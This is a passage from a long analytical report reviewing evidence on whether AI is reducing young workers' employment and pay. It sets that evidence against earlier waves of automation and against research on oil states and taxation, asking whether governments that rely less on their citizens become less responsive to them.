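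The September 2026 version of *Graduating into Disruption* found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points for the most exposed new graduates, and their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Unlike a payroll study of programmers, it can track graduates who never become programmers and work in a shop or a restaurant instead. That makes it the strongest evidence so far that some people are losing income, not just changing occupation. But exposed majors may have suffered for other reasons too. Computer science graduates, for example, entered the job market after technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.

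*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026), also from September, reached a more reassuring result. Fairlie and Wu used the Current Population Survey, the monthly survey behind the official unemployment rate, to study graduates aged 22 to 25 who were no longer in school. Unemployment in this group is always nearly two percentage points higher in summer, when new graduates start looking for work, so they compared June, July and August of 2026 with earlier summers.

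Fairlie and Wu found no unusual rise in unemployment among young graduates in summer 2026, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. When they also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking for one, the rate was nearly two percentage points higher, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

Both September papers could be right. If the most exposed majors produced a fifth of all graduates, a 5-point fall in those graduates' employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by only one point, which is hard to detect in a survey. A graduate who takes a badly paid shop job still counts as employed. Fairlie and Wu also compared 2026 with the previous four years, so a decline that began in 2023 would already be in their baseline. Their result is good evidence against a sudden collapse in 2026 but weaker evidence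 against a slow deterioration.

### Who is unemployed, and why

Several regional Federal Reserve banks have also studied unemployment. Kaymak (2026) of the Cleveland Fed found in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young. Workers in these occupations weren't losing or leaving their jobs any faster, but they were taking longer to find new ones.

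In January, the Dallas Fed had also found a link between exposure and lower employment only for young workers, and no sign that layoffs caused it. It attributed the link to fewer people moving straight into a job from outside the workforce, for example from university. This could easily go unnoticed in unemployment figures by occupation, since someone who has never had a job has no previous occupation.

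AI can't explain all of the weakness in hiring. Borovičková and Macaluso of the Richmond Fed found in *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026) that job finding fell most among people with stable work histories in occupations highly exposed to AI. But less exposed workers accounted for about half of the total fall since mid-2023. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen for young people both with and without degrees, although those without degrees do much less exposed work. The institute concludes that AI is probably not driving the weakness. That may be true of the general slowdown, but AI could still be making things worse for some graduates.

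### Evidence from Denmark and elsewhere

Danish data let economists compare people who use AI with people who don't, while American studies mostly compare occupations that could use it with ones that couldn't. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces in eleven occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, journalism, software development and teaching. They matched the answers to government records of each person's pay and hours.

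Workers who used chatbots earned the same and worked the same hours as similar workers who didn't. The estimates rule out average effects of more than 2% two years after ChatGPT's release. Earnings and hours were also no different for people who used chatbots every day or said they saved a lot of time.

Among chatbot users whose employers had AI initiatives, about 17% had taken on new tasks, such as checking what AI wrote, compared with 8% of users whose employers had none. Most users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other work. Users were somewhat more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. People who switch jobs may be unusually ambitious, so chatbots did not necessarily cause the faster growth.

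Employment of young workers in occupations exposed to AI has fallen in Denmark too. But Humlum and Vestergaard found that workplaces that encouraged chatbot use were not responsible for the decline, because those workplaces hired and lost young workers at about the same rate as others. This is a serious problem for the simplest explanation, that firms buy AI and then hire fewer juniors.

AI could reduce hiring in ways the Danish comparison would miss. A firm might stop hiring because it expects AI to do the work next year, or because it is losing customers to a competitor that already uses AI. About 40% of workers had also used chatbots for work even where their employer did nothing to support it, which makes the comparison less clear. The records end in December 2024, before AI agents could do tasks that take a person a week, so the Danish results are excellent evidence about early chatbots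 but little help in judging the systems of late 2026.

The evidence from elsewhere in Europe is mixed. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, reports that researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young workers exposed to AI in Britain. According to Policy Gradients' *The Bottom Rung*, Bick and colleagues tracked how quickly firms adopted AI in the United States and Europe and found that adoption had not reduced employment in either.

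### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears once one looks at what each study measured.

| Study | Data | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payroll company | Workers aged 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | Employment gap of 19% |
| Tucker | US employer records | Workers aged 22–24 in more and less exposed industries | Employment down 12% in the most exposed |
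| Orr and colleagues | US records of graduates | New graduates of more and less exposed majors | Employment down 5 points, earnings down 13% |
| Fairlie and Wu | US household survey | Recent graduates in 2026, in earlier summers, and other workers | No significant rise in unemployment |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish surveys and pay records | Users and non-users of chatbots | No effect on pay or hours above 2% |

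Studies of hiring tend to find larger effects from AI than studies of unemployment do. A person who can't get an office job may take another kind of job, stay at university or stop looking, and is not counted as unemployed in any of these cases. Studies of young workers also find larger effects than studies of all workers, because young people depend on new hiring and are too few for a large change in their employment to affect the total much. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample.

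The main American result holds under different measures of exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried five other measures, and with each, employment of young workers fell by 10% to 13% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. It matters more whether economists measure exposure to AI or, like Humlum and Vestergaard, its adoption. An apparent effect of exposure may come from something else that affected the same occupations. Measuring adoption avoids some of this problem, but firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may be growing faster anyway.

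Remote work is one factor whose effects are hard to separate from those of AI. Jobs that people can do from home are often jobs that AI can help with, and some economists think firms are reluctant to hire juniors they rarely meet. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job advertisements, and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that accounting for it makes little difference in the ADP data, even when they followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could. Fairlie and Wu found no overall rise in unemployment, but some evidence of a link with remote work in 2026.

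Researchers also disagree about how much weight to give such early results. In October 2025 Gimbel, of Yale University's Budget Lab, described the effects as "very specific impacts in very targeted populations" (Fortune, *The Gen Z hiring nightmare is real*, 2025). She thought a slowing economy was a more likely cause of young people's difficulties in general. A review from Brookings, a Washington research institute, calls the evidence inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. Given the government records published in 2026, it no longer seems premature to say that young workers in exposed fields are getting fewer jobs, but it is still premature to say that AI is the main reason.

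### The dispute over pay

In July 2026 Edlich and Slok, economists at the investment firm Apollo Global Management, argued that AI was reducing pay but not employment. They compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and reported "a 6.7% decline in real wage growth" in those where people use Claude most, with no detectable effect on jobs.

The 6.7% figure could mean at least three things. Suppose someone earns $50,000 and would normally get a 2% raise after inflation, or $1,000. If her wage growth fell by 6.7%, her raise would be $933, and she might not notice the difference. Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026) instead describes wage growth as 6.7 percentage points lower, which would cut her pay by $2,350 if it happened in a single year. The third possibility is that her pay ended up 6.7% lower than it would otherwise have been, a loss of about $3,350 a year.

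The last reading best fits the rest of Edlich and Slok's paper. They estimate that 5.8 million workers together lose $28 billion a year. That is about $4,800 each, or 6.7% of a $72,000 salary.

There are good reasons to doubt Edlich and Slok's finding of a 24.3% decline for service workers and no significant effect on top earners. It is hard to believe that AI has had so large an effect on service workers' pay without affecting its best-paid users. Pay at the bottom rose unusually fast after the pandemic as employers struggled to find staff, so growth might have slowed later even without AI. The paper also comes from an investment firm and has not been peer-reviewed. The finding may still be correct, but it is not enough to establish that AI is holding wages down.

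Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, compared occupations at the 90th and 10th percentiles of exposure to generative AI. In government data, wages were 4.9% lower in the more exposed occupations, with no detectable change in employment. In data from the company Revelio, advertised wages were 8.7% lower and starting wages 10.8% lower.

The government wage survey that Azar and colleagues used combines responses from about three years to produce each year's figures, which makes it hard to tell when a change began. Their results also conflict with the payroll study, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment had changed but base pay had barely moved, with no obvious link between exposure and starting pay for young hires. Azar and colleagues found the reverse, so the two papers support each other less than their gloomy conclusions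 suggest.

The wage findings may conflict partly because they are based on different definitions of pay. ADP's figures leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which are a large part of income in many exposed occupations. Average pay in an occupation can also change when the mix of workers changes. If a firm stops hiring juniors on $50,000 and keeps its seniors on $100,000, average pay rises even though nobody got a raise. It seems likely that AI has reduced pay for some new entrants, but it is still quite uncertain whether it has done so for people who already have jobs.

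### The economy as a whole

The United States showed no sign of mass job loss by autumn 2026. The labour economist Guy Berger (2026) reported in September, in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, that new claims for unemployment benefits had been below 200,000 for two weeks in a row, lower than their already low level in the first half of the year. He also found that job advertisements on Indeed had stopped falling after almost four years of annual declines. He called this perhaps a recovery, but definitely not a boom.

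Low unemployment benefit claims suggest that there are few layoffs, but they are a poor measure of unemployment among new graduates. People generally need a work history to claim, so someone who never gets a first job doesn't appear in the figures. SIEPR put unemployment among new graduates at 5.6% in early 2026.

Layoffs caused by AI are harder to count than total layoffs because employers' explanations may be unreliable. A company that blames AI for job cuts may be telling the truth, or it may prefer to look modern rather than admit that it hired too many people. Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs that firms were cutting. He invests in AI companies, but he has a point about the timing. Employers may also keep quiet about AI's role in job cuts to avoid upsetting their staff.

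*California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026), produced with the state's employment department, tracks AI-related job loss through unemployment insurance claims, which avoids relying on what companies say. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the group's research as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees. If this holds up, California would be an exception to the national pattern of low hiring and few layoffs, which is plausible because so many technology companies are there.

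AI also creates jobs, such as those for electricians who wire data centres. Any total of AI's effect on employment should include these jobs, but many will last only until construction ends. A country could have low unemployment during a construction boom while permanently losing office jobs.

### What would show that people are losing income and bargaining power

The most direct evidence for the third link would be a lasting fall in the labour share, such as the drop of about four points by 2030 in Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario. A one-point fall in a single year would be weak evidence, because profits rise and fall with the business cycle and statisticians often revise the figures. Those factors would be much less likely to explain a fall of several points over five years, mainly in the industries that use AI most.

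The gap for young workers is far too small to cause such a fall by itself. People aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations were at most about 6% of workers in the ADP sample in November 2022. If their employment had kept pace with their less exposed peers', the sample would now have about 1.2% more workers. Total wages would be about 0.6% lower if the country resembled the sample, the missing workers would have earned half the average wage, and none of them found another job. If output stayed the same, the labour share would then fall by roughly a third of a percentage point. A change that small could easily go unnoticed in official figures.

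Productivity also matters, because firms that successfully replace people with AI should produce more per worker. If average pay grew more slowly than productivity, workers would be missing out on the gains, but economists would still have to compare industries to tell whether AI was responsible.

Evidence about individual people could come sooner. The 13% drop in earnings for the most exposed graduates would be much more worrying if they were still behind after five or ten years than if they caught up by age thirty. It would also be worrying if experienced workers who lost an exposed job had to accept much lower pay in the next one. So far, experienced workers in exposed occupations have done well in the payroll data.

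Bargaining power is harder to measure than pay, but job changes help indicate it, because most workers get a better deal by finding another employer or convincing their current one that they could. Azar and colleagues found that workers in more exposed occupations move directly from one job to another significantly less often. This finding is closer to the third link than a fall in hiring alone, although people also change jobs less when the whole job market is slow.

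A recession could raise unemployment sharply even if AI played no part. A wider gap between exposed and less exposed occupations wouldn't be enough evidence either, because the gap can grow when less exposed workers do better. Even a large fall in exposed jobs would mainly support the second link if the workers who lost them found equally good work elsewhere.

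## Evidence from earlier waves of automation

Payroll records since 2022 cover less than four years, which is too short to show whether people who lose work to AI will recover. Records of earlier automation cover decades. They can help show whether displaced workers found equally good jobs, which bears on the third link (the loss of income and bargaining power), and whether those workers could still put pressure on governments, which bears on the fourth.

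### British wages during the Industrial Revolution

British workers eventually gained a great deal from machines, but it took a long time. According to the standard estimates used in *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009), output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. The period of slow wage growth was ending just as Friedrich Engels published his famous account of the misery of English workers.

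| Growth per year | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

The labour share fell from about 60% in the late eighteenth century to around half by the middle of the nineteenth, while the share going to profits more than doubled. Allen argues that new technology made capital more profitable, and its owners saved and invested part of the profits. By mid-century they had built up as much capital as the new technology required, and wages began to rise with productivity. By about 1900 the labour share was back to about 60%. Korinek and Suh model this race between automation and capital accumulation.

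Some historians dispute the figures. Gregory Clark estimates that wages grew faster and output more slowly, which would mean that workers gained the most throughout. Allen finds Clark's estimates unconvincing. The dispute also affects the profit share, because Allen calculates profits as what is left of national income after wages and rents. Other historians accept that wages stagnated but blame bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the tariffs that kept grain expensive until 1846. Allen's model reproduces the stagnation without any of these, which shows that technology could have caused it but doesn't prove that it did.

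Even on Allen's figures, wages stagnated rather than collapsed. But someone who started work at 15 in 1800 would have been about 45 when average wages started to grow. Averages also don't show what happened to the workers whose trades the machines took over.

### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

Economists have followed the workers displaced by automation in one occupation, telephone operating. In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Over the next twenty years, telephone companies installed mechanical switches in exchanges serving more than half of the US network, and callers dialled for themselves. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied 2,846 smaller cities, 261 of which had adopted mechanical switching by 1940. When a city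 adopted it, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50% to 80%.

Women who already worked as telephone operators did badly when their city changed over to mechanical switching. Feigenbaum and Gross linked the women's census records ten years apart, using family trees from a genealogy website to trace those who changed their names at marriage. They compared the operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods. Operators aged 26 or over in cities that had changed over were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all a decade later. Among operators of all ages who still had jobs, about 10% had moved to a lower-paying occupation because of the change. Many operators would have left work anyway, so the effect on those who had wanted to stay was larger than these averages.

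Young women who reached working age later did much better. Their employment rate did not measurably change, even though jobs that had employed nearly 2% of working women in their group had disappeared. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, or took lower-paid restaurant jobs. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs was in industries that had not previously employed secretaries, which suggests that employers found new uses for the available workers.

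This result is uncertain because the margin of error includes a fall in employment as large as the loss of operators' jobs. The recovery was also weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression.

The case is evidence that a local economy can absorb the sudden loss of one common job, but it is a poor guide to who will suffer from AI. In American payroll records since 2022, young people have fared poorly in occupations exposed to AI, while experienced workers have done well.

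### Industrial robots

Towns that depended on manufacturing adjusted less well to robots. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied programmable machines that weld, paint or assemble without an operator. They scored each area by the industries its people had worked in before robots spread, and by how quickly those industries adopted robots in Europe, so an area full of car workers scored highly. They used this score because a factory might buy robots when it was already in trouble, which could make a simple comparison of places with many and few robots misleading. High-scoring areas had not done worse than others between 1970 and 1990.

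Between 1993 and 2007, the United States added about one robot for every thousand workers. In an average area, this reduced the share of people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77%, compared with an area with no exposure to robots. Each robot eliminated about six local jobs. Some of these jobs were in shops and building firms, because people who had lost work or pay had less to spend.

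The national loss was smaller, at about 3.3 jobs per robot, because people elsewhere benefited from cheaper goods. This estimate relies on a model of how areas trade with each other, so it is less certain than the local one. MIT Sloan puts the total at about 400,000 jobs, well under 1% of US employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo also cite Graetz and Michaels, who compared industries across countries and found that robots raised wages overall but reduced employment of low-skilled workers.

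By 2007, new work had not fully replaced the lost jobs in the same places. The main estimates end that year, so they don't show whether those places recovered later.

### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

The most encouraging evidence is that much of today's work is new. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of about 35,000 job titles to classify the jobs people report. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2023) compared successive editions of the index to find titles that reflected new kinds of work, such as fingernail technician, added in 2000, and solar photovoltaic electrician, added in 2018. They estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 worked under titles added since 1940.

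The Bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title, so the figure is rough. If an occupation has a million workers and 40 of its 100 titles are new, the method assumes that 400,000 of those workers do new work. Some new titles also describe old activities that had become common enough to list, such as "sommelier," which entered the index only in 2010.

The same economists later used people's own descriptions of their jobs and found that 18% of workers in 2011–2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970, according to Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* (2026). MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers* reports that about 7% of workers in 1950 were in work that had emerged since 1930. Both figures come to slightly less than 4% of workers per decade. At that pace, only about 30% of workers in 2018 would have been in work introduced since 1940,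 so the 60% estimate is probably too high, although the two methods may not count the same things as new.

The people who lose old jobs are often not the ones who get new work. A machinist who loses his job at 58, for example, probably won't become a solar electrician. Stone Center reports that workers under 30 are the most likely to be in new work and those aged 55 to 64 the least. Graduates are also more likely to get it. In recent decades, new work for people without degrees has mostly been in health and personal services, which tend to pay less than the factory and office jobs that were new in 1950.

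The balance between lost and new work may also have worsened. Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents with descriptions of occupations to separate inventions that do workers' tasks from inventions that improve what workers produce. Inventions that improve what workers produce lead to new job titles and more employment, while those that do workers' tasks only reduce employment. MIT News' *Does technology help or hurt employment* reports that automation did more than twice as much damage to employment in 1980–2018 as in the previous forty years, while the benefit from the other inventions grew much less. Autor and colleagues warn that their measures are too crude to draw firm conclusions about this change. Autor says there is "no law" that gains and losses must balance, though he adds that every period so far has created some new work.

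### Radiology since 2016

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, radiologists are still in short supply. Chicago Booth Review reports that some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month.

The backlog of scans helps explain why the forecast failed. While scans are waiting, a radiologist who saves an hour with AI can use it to read more of them, so the hospital has no reason to dismiss her. That could change if hospitals cleared their backlogs and AI could also check patients' histories and discuss findings with the patients' doctors.

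Some forecasts about machines and work have failed for different reasons. In 1965 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. He was wrong about the technology. Geoffrey Hinton, in his forecast about radiologists, was mostly right about the technology but wrong about what employers would do with it. AI can now finish some tasks that take a person a week, so Simon's mistake offers much less reassurance about current forecasts than Hinton's does.

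### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

In the early nineteenth century, English farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, which meant beating grain out of its husks by hand. Horse-powered threshing machines made each worker about five times as productive. In August 1830, labourers in Kent began the "Captain Swing" riots, which spread to 45 counties and involved more than 3,000 incidents, including arson, looting and attacks on machines.

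Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to work out which parishes had threshing machines. The probability of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with machines and 13.6% in the rest. The two groups might have differed in other ways, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes with different soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers tended not to grow on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots in 1830–1832, but no more unrest in earlier decades. This is good evidence that the machines helped cause the riots, provided soil did not affect the riots in some other way.

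The size of the effect is much less certain. A simple comparison gives about 0.4 extra riots per machine, while the method based on soil gives more than six. The advertisements used to count machines missed most of them, which probably explains part of the difference. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but machines had been advertised in only 36 of those.

Labourers protested less where they could leave for work elsewhere. In parishes closer to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only about a third as strong. If AI reduced demand for many kinds of work at once, fewer people would have other work to move to, and unrest might be greater than after most earlier inventions.

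The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, but the rioters may still have had some success. Caprettini and Voth write that the riots ushered in a period of institutional reform, including the extension of the vote in 1832. Their 2017 working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the areas that rioted, though the published article leaves this out.

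Farmers still needed these labourers, however. The machines took away winter work, but summer unemployment was no higher in areas that had adopted them. The riots therefore show what people can do after losing some, but not all, of their economic role.

### Robots, imports and votes

In modern democracies, people who lose work more often respond by voting. Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen found in *Political Machinery* (2018) that Donald Trump did better in the 2016 presidential election in areas more exposed to robots. Like automation, competition from imports can close factories. David Autor, David Dorn, Gordon Hanson and Kaveh Majlesi found in *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020) that areas whose industries competed with Chinese imports became more likely to elect Republicans to Congress, and that moderate Democrats lost ground there.

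Both papers compare places, so they don't show that the people who changed their votes were the ones who had lost work. They also don't show that voting brought the work back. But together with the riots, they suggest that displaced people and their neighbours keep enough influence to disrupt politics and help decide who governs. This is evidence against a simple version of the fourth link, in which people lose their political influence soon after they lose their jobs.

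Earlier waves of automation are weak evidence about what would happen if hardly anyone's work were needed. Robots displaced a small fraction of American workers, and firms still depended on the rest. Displaced workers could still vote, and the government relied on most people's taxes and on human soldiers and officials.

### The comparison with horses

The economist Wassily Leontief thought machines might replace people as tractors had replaced farm horses. Acemoglu and Restrepo quote his doubt that new industries could employ everybody who wanted a job, and note that his prediction has not come true.

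The history of working horses shows why past experience can be an unreliable guide. Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) reports that England had more working horses in 1901 than ever before, about 3.25 million, even though steam had been spreading for a century. Trains had taken over long journeys, but horses still ploughed fields and hauled loads over short distances. Once the internal combustion engine could do those jobs too, the number of working horses fell to fewer than two million by 1924. Clark points out that there was always some wage at which all the horses could have stayed in work, but it would not have paid for their feed.

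Work for horses grew alongside the use of engines during the nineteenth century and later collapsed. Someone in 1900 could have cited a hundred years of evidence that engines create work for horses. Korinek and Suh's wage curve similarly rises before it collapses.

Unlike horses, however, people can own property, so a worker with savings can hold shares in the company that replaces her. People can also vote to tax the machines' owners, and they can write rules that reserve work for humans or keep a machine out. According to Chicago Booth Review, Elizabeth I refused a patent for a knitting machine in 1589 because she feared it would make beggars of her subjects.

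These advantages protect people's income and influence better than they protect wages. But they last only while institutions respect them, and the fourth link gives reason to doubt that institutions will. The comparison with horses is therefore a reason to doubt that wages will hold up just because they always have, but it doesn't show that people must share the horses' fate.

### What new work would have to be like

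For new work to keep replacing automated jobs, people would have to do it better or more cheaply than AI for long enough to make a living from it. A telephone switch could only connect calls, so it was no threat to a young woman who became a typist instead of an operator. A general-purpose AI might learn a new job as quickly as she could. Autor argues that well-paid work depends on scarce expertise. An AI that any firm could copy might make new expertise abundant as soon as somebody developed it.

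New work would also have to appear quickly. If it has employed a little under 4% of workers per decade, and AI took over a tenth of today's work in ten years, new work would have to appear more than twice as fast as before to employ everyone displaced. It might not have to employ them all, since some could move into growing occupations that already exist, as the young women who went to work in restaurants did.

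The people who lost work would need to be able to get the new jobs. Past experience suggests this would be hard for older workers, such as the operators who were still out of work ten years later. Employers who want new skills could hire people in their twenties and leave everyone else to compete for the remaining jobs.

Finally, someone has to be willing to pay for the work, and that can be a government. The Stone Center describes how the United States built large factories during the Second World War. By 1950, the share of workers in new kinds of jobs was 0.35 percentage points higher in counties that got a factory than in similar counties that didn't. The difference was small, but the two groups of counties had not differed in 1940, so the factories probably caused it.

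## Evidence from states that depend little on their citizens

When earlier machines displaced people, governments still needed most of their citizens. To test the fourth link, in which institutions respond less to people they no longer need, we need evidence from governments that depend less on their citizens. Oil states come closest, because their rulers can pay officials and soldiers without taxing people's work. There is also evidence from periods when governments came to need more people, as they did when they raised mass armies.

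### The case that oil weakens democracy

In 1970 Hossein Mahdavy argued in an essay on Iran that a government with a large foreign income could expand without taxing its citizens, and could use the money to bribe pressure groups and coerce dissidents. Later scholars shortened this to "no representation without taxation", according to Smith and Waldner in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*. The phrase reverses a familiar account of early modern England and France, in which rulers who needed taxes had to give taxpayers a say.

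*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) describes several ways in which oil could protect a ruler. People who pay little tax may demand less of their government. Public jobs and benefits can keep them content, and a rich government can pay for more soldiers and police or stop independent groups from forming. Oil can also make a country rich without the education and specialised jobs that give workers bargaining power. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that oil made the rulers of Kuwait and Qatar less accountable to their merchants. But he also quotes John Waterbury, who thought that heavy taxes in the Middle East had provoked revolts without creating pressure for democracy.

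Ross tested the theory on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country from 0 to 10 for democracy and checked whether those with larger oil exports relative to their economies scored lower five years later. He accounted for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD group of rich countries and each country's earlier democracy score. A country that relied on oil as heavily as Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 scored about 1.5 points lower as a result. Other minerals had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. That fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings governments little money.

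The effect was larger in poor countries. Ross's model predicts that a country of 20 million people that starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year will lose 0.93 points if its income per person is $800, but only 0.16 points if its income per person is $8,000.

Ross found less support for any single explanation. The estimated effect of oil on democracy fell by 17% when Ross accounted for the share of government revenue from taxes on income, profits, goods and services. It fell by 7% when he accounted for government consumption, and by 6% when he accounted for military spending. Most of the effect remained each time, so low taxes probably explain only a small part of why oil states are less democratic.

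### Why later studies disagreed

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged these findings in 2011. Using data going back to 1800, they compared each country with itself at other times and found no resource curse. Simply comparing Saudi Arabia with Sweden, for instance, reveals little about the effect of oil, because Saudi Arabia had a king before it had oil. Ross had acknowledged in a footnote that oil's effect lost statistical significance when he made the same kind of comparison as Haber and Menaldo, as did the effects of most of his other variables.

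In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was partly right. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies kept most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Oil also has a strong effect after 1980 when each country is compared with itself over time.

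Haber and Menaldo also pointed out that most of 53 resource-rich countries eventually became more democratic. Andersen and Ross reply that countries without oil made much more progress over the same period. The resource-rich countries might therefore have become democratic faster without their resources.

Ross was defending his own theory, but Lall reached the same conclusion in 2017 after statistically filling gaps in the data. The timing also makes sense, because oil can make a government less dependent on taxpayers only if the government receives the money.

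Smith and Waldner think that any oil curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers have become democratic, while political outcomes have varied among those in Africa and Southeast Asia. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's finding that oil-rich countries in Latin America were more democratic on average than their neighbours.

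Even the Arabian pattern may be misleading. Waldner and Smith, in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics*, argue that oil helped determine which territories there became independent countries. Suppose there were once ten small monarchies, five with oil and five without, and larger neighbours absorbed the five without. The data would contain only the five oil-rich autocracies, so oil would appear to cause autocracy even if it had no effect. When Waldner and Smith correct for this, oil's effect on the survival of autocracies is negligible.

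This is a serious objection to any single worldwide estimate. Ross's estimate shrank by about 60% when he accounted separately for the Arabian Peninsula, but remained statistically significant. The objection is weaker against studies that follow the same countries as their oil income changes.

### What happens when oil production falls

Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, followed 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Their democracy scores rose by about nine points on a 100-point scale in the 15 years after the peak, relative to the general trend among these countries. This was a substantial change from an average score of only 37. The rise was about 13 points in countries whose production peaked after 1980, when governments were collecting more of the oil profits.

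Government revenue fell by about 10% of GDP over ten years. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive, while state violence stayed level at first and later declined.

This is some of the best evidence for the fourth link, because governments lost income that did not depend on their people and then became more responsive to them. Other events could have coincided with the peaks, although the peaks came in different years and democracy had not been rising unusually fast before them. The 36 countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

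The evidence that oil keeps autocrats in power is stronger than the evidence that it destroys democracies. In *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, Schmoll and Swenson find no consensus that a general resource curse exists, but substantial evidence that oil stabilises authoritarian rule. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* describes a study of 1,255 leaders in 158 countries, in which giant oil discoveries made leaders less likely to lose power only where democracy was weak.

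### Do people who pay tax demand more?

Experiments can isolate the effect of taxation in a way that comparisons between countries can't. Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* studies a property tax campaign in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The provincial government sent tax collectors to a random selection of the city's 356 neighbourhoods. Compliance was 11.6% in those neighbourhoods and 0.1% in the rest.

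People in the taxed neighbourhoods were also about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government, which implies a rise from roughly 16% to 21%. Taking part required real commitment. Weigel found that it cost the average person as much as a household earned in a day.

Most residents of the taxed neighbourhoods did not pay, so being asked to pay may have mattered more than paying. They came to believe that the government had more money and a greater duty to provide services. ICTD, a research centre on taxation, notes that this was the first time many residents had been asked to pay property tax, and that the effect might fade as they got used to being asked.

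Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, ran an experiment with 1,863 people in Indonesia to compare taxes with windfalls such as oil money. People were more motivated to monitor and punish the government when they paid taxes, according to the Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*. But PoliSciData, a political science teaching site, reports that the difference disappeared once people learned how the government spent the money. Other researchers reproduced seven of eight claims, at least approximately, from Paler's data, according to FORRT's entry on the paper. This checks her calculations but doesn't test whether people elsewhere would behave the same way.

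People may therefore care less about where public money comes from than about whether they think of it as theirs. Alvarado (2024) tested this with a survey experiment in Peruvian districts that receive fees from mining companies. The experiment varied the source of the money and people's sense of owning it while keeping the budget the same. A sense of ownership was easier to create over taxes than over mining fees, but many people were barely aware of the taxes they paid, which weakened the effect.

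Windfalls don't always replace taxes, either. Olsson and Valsecchi compared neighbouring Indonesian districts before and after a 1999 reform gave some of them resource revenue. The districts that received it spent more but did not lower local taxes. In Brazil, researchers found that extra revenue for municipalities increased corruption, helped incumbents and attracted worse politicians. But local governments are a limited guide to national ones, since they can't raise an army or cancel an election.

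The experiments all measured what citizens demanded, but the fourth link also depends on whether governments give in to those demands. A full town hall puts more pressure on officials who need the attendees' taxes than on officials who can pay themselves from another source.

### Soldiers, revolts and the vote

Rulers have also needed people to fight. In *Forged Through Fire*, John Ferejohn and Frances Rosenbluth argue that rulers granted political rights when war made them depend on ordinary people. In 1918, after four years of war, Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, to servicemen from the age of 19, and to many women over 30. Americans who wanted to lower the voting age during the Vietnam War argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote, and they succeeded in 1971. Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies in the First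 World War increased taxes on the rich much more than countries that did not.

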